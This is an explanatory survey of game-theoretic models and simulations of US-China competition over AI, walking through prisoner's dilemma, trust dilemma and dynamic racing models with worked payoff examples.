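# Models and Simulations of US-China Competition over AI Compute and Influence

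## What the models represent and the terms they use

Models of US-China competition over artificial intelligence (AI) are simplified descriptions of how the two governments, and the AI companies in each country, might act while each country tries to lead in a technology that could give it power over the other. Researchers write these models as equations, run them as computer simulations or play them out as games. The central question is when a country would race, meaning that it advances its AI as fast as it can and accepts more risk to be ahead, and when it would hold back.

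The technology is usually a hypothetical successor to today's AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, study artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The choice of technology affects how much a country gains by coming first. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to hold ASI gains a decisive military advantage that undermines even a rival's nuclear deterrent. They take this assumption from advocates of a race in order to see what follows from it, and do not defend it themselves. In the RAND model,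 the first country may gain new markets, military advantage and influence over standards, but the second also gains from adopting the technology.

The two governments are nearly always those of the United States and China because the computing infrastructure and talent that ASI would require are immensely concentrated (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The contest over AI is also part of a wider strategic rivalry between the two countries, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents it that way.

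Companies, though, do most of the building. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country steers its firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two profit-maximising firms, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Applying the model to countries would also involve changing what the players lose in a disaster. A firm in the model loses only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also counted the losses to society would find restraint easier to sustain.

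Another assumption is that both governments want the same prize. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI, and want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care and other sectors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's model in particular, because a state that does not believe in the prize has no reason to race for it. But Chan adds that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Leaders' beliefs about their rivals can matter too. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think a rival's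 AI can do, whether or not they are right.

### Compute, capital and influence

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival powers. It divides a company's compute among serving customers, capability research (making models more capable) and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so using more for one leaves less for the others. At full speed, 45 percent of the compute goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

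A country with less total compute than its rival might match the rival's best model and still run far fewer copies of it across its economy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many units or try many designs. A single figure for total compute also doesn't show which inputs are scarce. Chan names electricity as a growing bottleneck for American data centres and advanced chip manufacturing as China's main near-term bottleneck.

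Capital is the money an actor can spend on compute, staff and research. Influence is an actor's power over others, whether through users, allies, technical standards, lobbying or the stories people believe about AI. It has no natural unit, so each modeller defines it to suit the question. Roussel and colleagues measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit falls as its rival's capability rises. Gan assigns each country a share of strategic control. A finding about one of these quantities does not automatically apply to the others.

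Money buys compute, compute improves models, better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue buys more compute. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes the company's own economics as much the same loop. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its finance chief, Friar (2026), reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both rose roughly tenfold, which fits the loop but does not show which drove which. OpenAI also needs investors, so it has a reason to present the two as linked.

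The loop can also break when influence does not bring in capital. Chan describes how Chinese companies have won developers around the world by releasing models that anyone may download and adapt, while American companies earn far more from models they keep closed.

Several models of racing leave out the loop in which revenue pays for compute and compute brings in more revenue. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a more capable firm earns more but cannot spend the money on going faster. Neither model can show whether a country that slows down also loses the revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

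### Payoffs and equilibrium

Most of the remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is a number for how much an actor values an outcome. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm of losing control of ASI on the same scale, so a harm of 3 would be three times as large as the benefit of winning safely.

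An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other actor's choice. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because even the friend who prefers the other shop would be worse off going there alone. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the players may not reach a good one. The theory also does not predict what the other player will do.

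Two small games appear throughout the literature. In the tables below, each country either races or holds back without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the US payoff, the second is China's, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

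| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the United States races either way, and China, which faces the same payoffs, does too. This is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each side with 1 when both could have had 10 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

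In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if it is not. The payoffs below are Katzke and Futerman's. (Their printed table matches their description only if the column player's number comes first, so the order here is reversed.)

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
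| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing past a restrained rival is now worth 2 instead of 12. Katzke and Futerman set this value low because a race to ASI could cause a war, a loss of control over the system, or an extreme concentration of power at home, so that even the winner does badly. With this change, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

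The better choice for the United States now depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p exceeds 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed 1/2. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the required confidence falls as the gap between the good and the bad equilibrium widens, and they conclude that inspections need not be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of p.

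Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether a government would rather overtake a rival that is holding back or hold back too. Abraham and colleagues can produce a game with either preference from the same equations, depending on how the advantage from accelerating alone compares with the shared risk. They call the version in which cooperation is stable a coordination game.

"Holding back" also covers several policies. In the RAND model, it means developing at a baseline pace instead of accelerating. For Roussel and colleagues, it means a complete pause. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to the maximum. A result that supports restraint may therefore be little evidence for or against a moratorium.

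### Hazard

One-shot games usually represent danger as a single cost or probability. Abraham and colleagues subtract a fixed cost from both countries' payoffs if either one accelerates, and Roussel and colleagues attach a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to racing. Models that follow a race over time need a rate instead, called a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

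In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap widens with time. Ten years at the same hazard give H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly risks would give an impossible 120 percent.

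Models differ on what causes the hazard, and therefore on what a pause can achieve. Gan separates the danger of using a system of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger from training, while the danger from existing systems continues but falls as safety research adds knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is zero until the most capable AI passes a steadily advancing safety threshold. After that, the hazard is either constant or grows with the gap between them, and a pause leaves the risk in place until the threshold catches up.

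### Assumptions, results and forecasts

An assumption is something a modeller puts into the model, and a result is what follows from the assumptions by algebra or computation. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it needs a separate argument that the assumptions match the real world.

A model's inputs and results are easy to confuse when both are numbers. In Gan's model, the 75 percent probability of catastrophe when development runs at full speed is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and then chose other values in the model to reproduce it. Economists call this calibration, and the targets can be measured data or, as here, somebody's judgment. One result of the model is that the trailing country initially owes about 81 percent of its progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader. Nobody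 has measured that share directly. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk, and also reports a case that uses 25 percent instead of 75.

Researchers have studied the contest in five ways, which support different kinds of claim. Equations solved on paper can prove what rational actors would do under stated assumptions, often for a whole range of values at once, but they cannot show that real governments have those payoffs. Calibrated simulations add dates and quantities and reveal which inputs matter most, though their output is no more reliable than the numbers that went in. (Not all of them concern the decision to race: Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the growth of national output in the two countries.)

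Games with people include laboratory experiments and tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments or companies and a facilitator rules on the results. They can reveal misunderstandings, bargains and moves that mathematical models left out, but the players do not face a government's stakes, and in a tabletop exercise the facilitator's own beliefs about AI shape what happens. Games with language models are cheap enough to repeat many times with one condition changed. They directly measure how those language models behave under the instructions given, so a claim about governments needs evidence that governments and the models act alike. The historical record shows what states did when the stakes were real, but it offers few cases, and these differ from AI in many respects. It also cannot show what either side would have done if its rival had chosen differently.

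## One-shot games: when racing is each state's best reply

In a one-shot game, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Neither can react, retaliate or learn, which is unlike any real contest between governments. The simplification is still useful because it isolates a claim that advocates of racing often make, that each country should race whatever the other does. In a model, whether that claim is true depends on the order of a few payoffs, and researchers disagree about the order.

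### Trading safety for speed

The foundational model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then picks a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

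A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually bigger than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

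Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take complete precautions and there is no risk. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity lowers this to 20 percent.

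The surprising result is about information. Take two teams again, with µ = 2 and full enmity:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 33 percent |
| Both capabilities | 42 percent |

A team that learns it is weak will probably lose if it plays safe, so it gives up little by taking risks. A strong team stays careful. Disasters therefore come mostly from races in which both teams happen to be weak. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its exact lead, and in this example it sets its safety level, s, equal to that lead. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the rival could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. Although the rival never wins, the chance of disaster rises as the lead shrinks.

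Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance all round is always safest, but that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. They also warn that secrecy gets in the way of the trust that agreements depend on, so their results don't show that governments should hide their progress. Abraham and colleagues cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, as evidence that changing what the players know can promote cooperation. Whether more information makes a race safer therefore depends on the model.

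The main objection to the Oxford model is that it leaves out the choice governments are now arguing about, which is whether to build at all. Teams can choose to be careful, but they can't decline to build and have no reason to prefer that nobody finishes. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than losing to its rival.

### One race, three games

A made-up example shows how adding a pause and a worse disaster changes the game. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs are in step 1 of the table, which lists only the American ones because China's are the mirror image.

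| Outcome | Step 1: no catastrophe cost | Step 2: cost of 1.5 if anyone races | Step 3: cost rises to 3 if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US races, China pauses | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| US pauses, China races | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

Step 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats pausing by 4 to 3 if China pauses and by 1 to 0 if China races.

In step 2, each country loses an expected 1.5 whenever either one races. For the United States, racing while China pauses is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from pausing together. If China races, the United States still does better by racing (−0.5) than by pausing (−1.5). The game is therefore a trust dilemma with a good equilibrium in which both pause and a bad one in which both race.

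Step 3 raises the penalty to 3 if both race. If China races, the US now gets −1.5 from pausing and −2 from racing. Pausing is therefore best whatever China does, and a treaty to pause would need no enforcement. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

The games in steps 2 and 3 differ in how much danger a country can remove by its own choice. In step 2, a racing China creates all the danger by itself, so an American pause would remove none of it, however large it is. If the danger lowered the US payoff by 100 instead of 1.5, the United States would get −99 by racing against a racing China and −100 by pausing. In step 3, a second racer adds to the danger, so pausing would remove some of it.

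But a large shared danger makes the bad equilibrium of step 2 easier to leave. If the harm is C, the United States does better by pausing once it puts the probability of a Chinese pause above 1/C. This threshold is two-thirds when C is 1.5 and only 1 percent when C is 100.

A fourth game, chicken, results if the cost is 0.5 when one country races and 2 when both do. Each country then wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) illustrate chicken with two teenagers driving towards a cliff, but they regard it as a poor description of AI.

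### What the lead is worth

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues covers the first two steps and shows what distinguishes them. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this value is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is less.

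Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 1 but not if it is 3. If the second country could adopt AGI quickly enough to raise B to 8, accelerating alone would gain only 0.6, and a cost of 1 would be enough to make restraint stable. Measures that spread the benefits can therefore favor restraint, just as evidence of danger can.

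No value of c produces the harmony game of step 3, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. They also assume that the danger is unrelated to the size of the prize, and that both governments see the same payoffs. Their report's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, but the equations do not establish whether the United States and China are in one. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, with mutual sabotage as its equilibrium, and finds that adding catastrophic risks could make cooperation possible.

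*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, separates the probability of catastrophe from its severity. Let winning safely be worth 1, losing be worth −1, and a pause by both sides be worth 0. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, and let that catastrophe be D times as bad as winning safely is good. The expected payoff from racing alone is then (1 − q) − qD. If q exceeds 1/(1 + D), this is below zero, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

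This condition does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, which helps answer the argument that a race is unavoidable because losing would be intolerable. But how bad losing would be does matter once a country is unsure what its rival will do. With q at 15 percent and D at 9, the United States should pause if it is at least 63 percent confident that China will. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises to about 72 percent. Someone who thinks that defeat means permanent subjugation can therefore accept the whole model and still conclude that the available evidence that China will pause is too weak to justify pausing.

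A reader of the post objected that leaders may value victory far more than the model's payoffs allow, for instance if they expect advanced AI to save them from ageing and death. The post's author also concedes that when a country would gain more from winning than it would lose from defeat, a very low q produces deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause. Calling that race a prisoner's dilemma would be too optimistic, because neither side would want the treaty even if it could be enforced perfectly.

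### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman also arrive at a trust dilemma, but for a different reason. They argue that the decisive military advantage expected from ASI is why states would race for it, and that it also makes the race too dangerous to want.

If ASI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see an ASI project as an existential threat and might attack the project before it finished. If the project survived, its owner would have to control a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that developers are most likely to lose control during such a jump. The danger therefore grows with the prize, contrary to the RAND model's assumption. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge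 of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

A state might run all three risks for a large enough reward, so the risks alone do not rule out a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule it out by also assuming what scholars of international relations call defensive realism, the view that states want above all to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. Such a state has nothing to fear from a rival that has stopped, so racing ahead would only add danger. A government that wanted supremacy, or simply the economic benefits of ASI, could rank the outcomes differently.

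An example in their paper shows how a state that cares only about survival could still race. In it, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. The decision would reverse if an agreement that the United States could verify lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build ASI to below 10 percent.

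Katzke and Futerman's argument about the third danger, the concentration of power, also applies more readily to Washington than to Beijing. They discuss it as a threat to liberal democracy, and a government that already concentrates power might see it as less of a danger, or even as attractive.

Several other authors also reject the prisoner's dilemma, though their reasons are not always compatible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma matrix in which only the ranking of the payoffs matters, then dispute that ranking. They argue that advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The second point is plausible, but a one-shot game cannot represent it because neither side sees the other's move before making its own.

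Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, doubts that the decisive advantage is attainable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and its advantage over China today is much smaller. If that is right, the winner of a race would gain less, but a rival would also have less reason to attack an ASI project, and the danger of such an attack was one of the reasons for restraint. Mateusz thinks a race without a decisive winner could end in an armed standoff like the Cold War.

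Babic and Wong argue that AI competition resembles a stag hunt because many people can use the same AI model without using it up, although its owner can shut others out. This shows that there are gains to share, but not that a country would rather share them than get ahead alone, as a stag hunt requires. An article in China-US Focus uses the prisoner's dilemma to make a political argument about AI governance, blaming Washington for putting its own interests first by moving from regulation to rapid development.

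Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security, contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the worked example, this is unconditionally true only in step 3. In step 2 it is true for a state that expects its rival to hold back, and in step 1 it is false. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, takes the step 2 position, arguing that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The two articles recommend similar policies, but if Martin and Kelly's claim held unconditionally, an agreement would not need inspections, whereas in Wagman's view it depends on inspections or some substitute for them.

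### Four worlds

The games so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one of them be ahead, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Their model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, sets what the loser gets if the winner's ASI is safe, which is 1 − W.
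- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable side wins. When it is near 0, even a tiny lead decides the race.
- Safety, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for a country that races, so a victory by a racing country carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes this severe. They also cite an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Typical median estimates for human extinction alone are closer to 5 percent.

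If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against a pausing rival gets a capability boost of 0.15. If the two countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

With these numbers and a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1), a country gets 0.5 on average if both pause and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races alone. These payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6. If C is lower, each side races whatever the other does, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. In the world of Trust, where C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each side pauses if the other does. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each side pauses regardless. These three worlds correspond to steps 1, 2 and 3 of the worked example.

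The boundaries move a good deal when the other quantities change. The following values, for two countries that are level, come from the formulas in the paper's appendix:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best regardless if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller prize favours restraint, as in the RAND model, and so does more uncertainty. In the equations, one of the two countries always ends up with ASI, so σ measures only how much luck affects who gets it first, and cutting corners gains a country less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues explain the effect of uncertainty by saying that countries unsure whether ASI is possible have less reason to sprint for it, but the equations don't include the possibility that it is impossible.

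The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap. Let Δ be 0.2 and C be 2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. The leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and it still wins 62 percent of the time if it pauses while the follower races. Against a racing follower, the leader's payoff is about 0.51 if it pauses and about 0.45 if it races, because racing would expose its own likely victory to the risk of catastrophe. By racing against a paused leader, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. So the leader pauses, the follower races, and neither gains by switching.

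This result counts against the hope that an American pause would lead to a Chinese one. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and the follower in this example has the same reason to refuse. If the prize were shared so that the loser of a safe race kept 40 percent of its value (W = 0.6), the follower would pause too, even with C still at 2.

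The models also make a close race look especially dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, the leader drops its precautions when the follower is near. Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption dominates near parity, and cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in support. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because cooperation could bring both powers to transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. They disagree because both models assume exactly one winner, which rules out the outcome the article recommends.

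A more serious problem for Roussel and colleagues is what they mean by a pause. They present the result as a case for a moratorium, but a country that pauses in their equations can still win, even against one that is racing. When both pause, one of them eventually builds ASI with no risk at all. That is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban, and a real moratorium with no safe ASI at the end of it would be worth less to both sides. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.)

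The 15 percent figure sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. Replacing it with 5 percent raises the lower boundary for level countries from 1.6 to about 2.9. So the case for restraint weakens if racing is safer than the 15 percent figure implies, though the smaller gain in speed offsets part of the change.

### Whose payoffs, and whose choice?

In all of these models, C or its equivalent has to be the cost as a government perceives it. Roussel and colleagues make this point and argue that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. They still judge that the room for a moratorium currently appears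 limited. Most of this evidence concerns Western researchers, publics and governments, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would weigh the same danger.

A difference in belief can prevent a mutual pause even if one side is very worried. For the level countries in the first row of the table, a government that puts C at 1 races whatever the other does. A second government that puts C at 5 would join a mutual pause but will not pause alone, so it races too. If it put C at 10, it would pause even though the first government races.

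Trump and Xi have taken different public positions on AI. After they met in September 2026, the Indian Express opinion column *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* reported that Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, while Xi stressed both countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control. Leaders have many reasons to say such things, so these statements are weak evidence of what either government would accept.

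A government is also not a single player. The same column describes a race among companies inside a race among countries, with the competitors in each unable to slow down because of their rivals. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also trying to win the next presidential election, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. The number of players can matter as much as their payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues compare races between two teams with races among five, and their results suggest that a contest between two governments may be more dangerous than a two-player model implies if several laboratories are really the ones competing.

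RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds a stage before the race in which each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. A state that cannot see what its companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise of restraint, so restraint can fail even when both governments want it. The paper therefore recommends compute registers, licences and facility audits. It also suggests that a state might help pay for its rival's oversight, because whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more costly.

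## Games over time: racing, pausing and striking first

If each side can watch the other and change course, a country can slow down and then speed up again if its rival keeps going, which makes restraint less risky than in a one-shot game. But a game played over time also gives countries new options, such as building in secret, deploying a system before it is safe, or sabotaging the other's data centres.

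Models of this kind descend from the economics of patent races. In early patent-race models, such as Glenn Loury's (1979), each firm chooses its research effort once. In later ones, by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987), firms observe each other's progress and respond to it. In these models, a firm that falls behind may give up, because research is costly, only the winner gets the patent, and the leader can speed up if it sees a laggard catching up. Fudenberg and Koh's model adds a danger that research creates for all firms. It also has no direct cost of development, so a laggard saves nothing by quitting.

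### Keeping pace with safety

The players in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that the model might apply to countries. Each firm's speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

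Until then, racing raises a firm's profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Two firms that both start at the threshold can also pace, which means they advance at exactly speed g and never face danger.

The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth. Racing also adds λ to the risk, which lowers the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

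Suppose α is 0.10 a year, β is 0.06 and g is 0.5. Then α − β is 0.04, so racing brings 4 percent growth and pacing brings 2 percent. The threshold hazard is 0.02 a year, enough to cancel the difference.

That condition only compares two joint outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh also derive exact cutoffs for when each is an equilibrium. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, not its history. A firm that abandons pacing gets no head start, because its rival sees the change at once and can speed up too. But a firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing forever, so pacing is an equilibrium only if it is worth at least that much. With a constant hazard, this gives the same cutoff as before, (1 − g)(α − β).

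Racing has a different cutoff, (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down alone gives up profit growth without getting its rival to slow down. In the example, the leader loses 5 percentage points of growth this way, whereas each firm would lose only 2 if both slowed down. So racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent and expresses values in years of current profit.

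| Annual hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 33 | 50 | Racing only |
| 3 percent | 33 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 6 percent | 33 | 14 | Pacing only |

If racing carries a 3 percent chance of disaster each year, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race, so an agreement could help. Over 20 years, that race would carry a 45 percent chance of disaster. At 1 percent a year, both firms race because it leaves them better off than pacing, and neither would want an agreement, even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster.

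If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, the cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that starts ahead has to slow down first. The follower races until it draws level, and then the two advance together. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader with a small lead slows down if it expects its rival to start pacing once they are level. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the US and China followed this equilibrium, Washington would give up its lead, expecting Beijing to then slow down. That would be hard for a government to do, but it would address Salib's point that China will not accept permanent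 second place.

Starting too late can also rule out restraint, because firms that pause above the threshold stay in danger, with no profit growth, until safety catches up. With the 3 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms would wait if safety would catch up in less than about six years. If it took longer, both would race, even under the strategy that has them pace once they are safe.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Firms cannot speed up safety progress, since its rate, g, is fixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a related benefit of waiting. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a model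 of countries racing to implement a risky technology, in which waiting lets them learn more.

The numbers would be different if the players were states instead of firms. Governments that care mainly about relative power gain little when both sides advance, so for them β would be close to α. If β were 0.09 instead of 0.06, pacing would become an equilibrium at a hazard of only 0.5 percent a year, but racing would also remain an equilibrium up to 5 percent. In this model, strong rivalry therefore makes mutual restraint more valuable but doesn't make the two sides any more likely to reach it.

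### Hidden progress and slow detection

In the games so far, each firm immediately sees the other's speed. But AI developers have internal models that the public has not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability earns profits, creates danger and is visible to the rival.

A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can now race in secret. With a one-year lag and g at 0.5, it gains half a year of full-speed development before its rival notices. The rival cannot erase that lead by racing in response, because both firms are then moving at the same speed.

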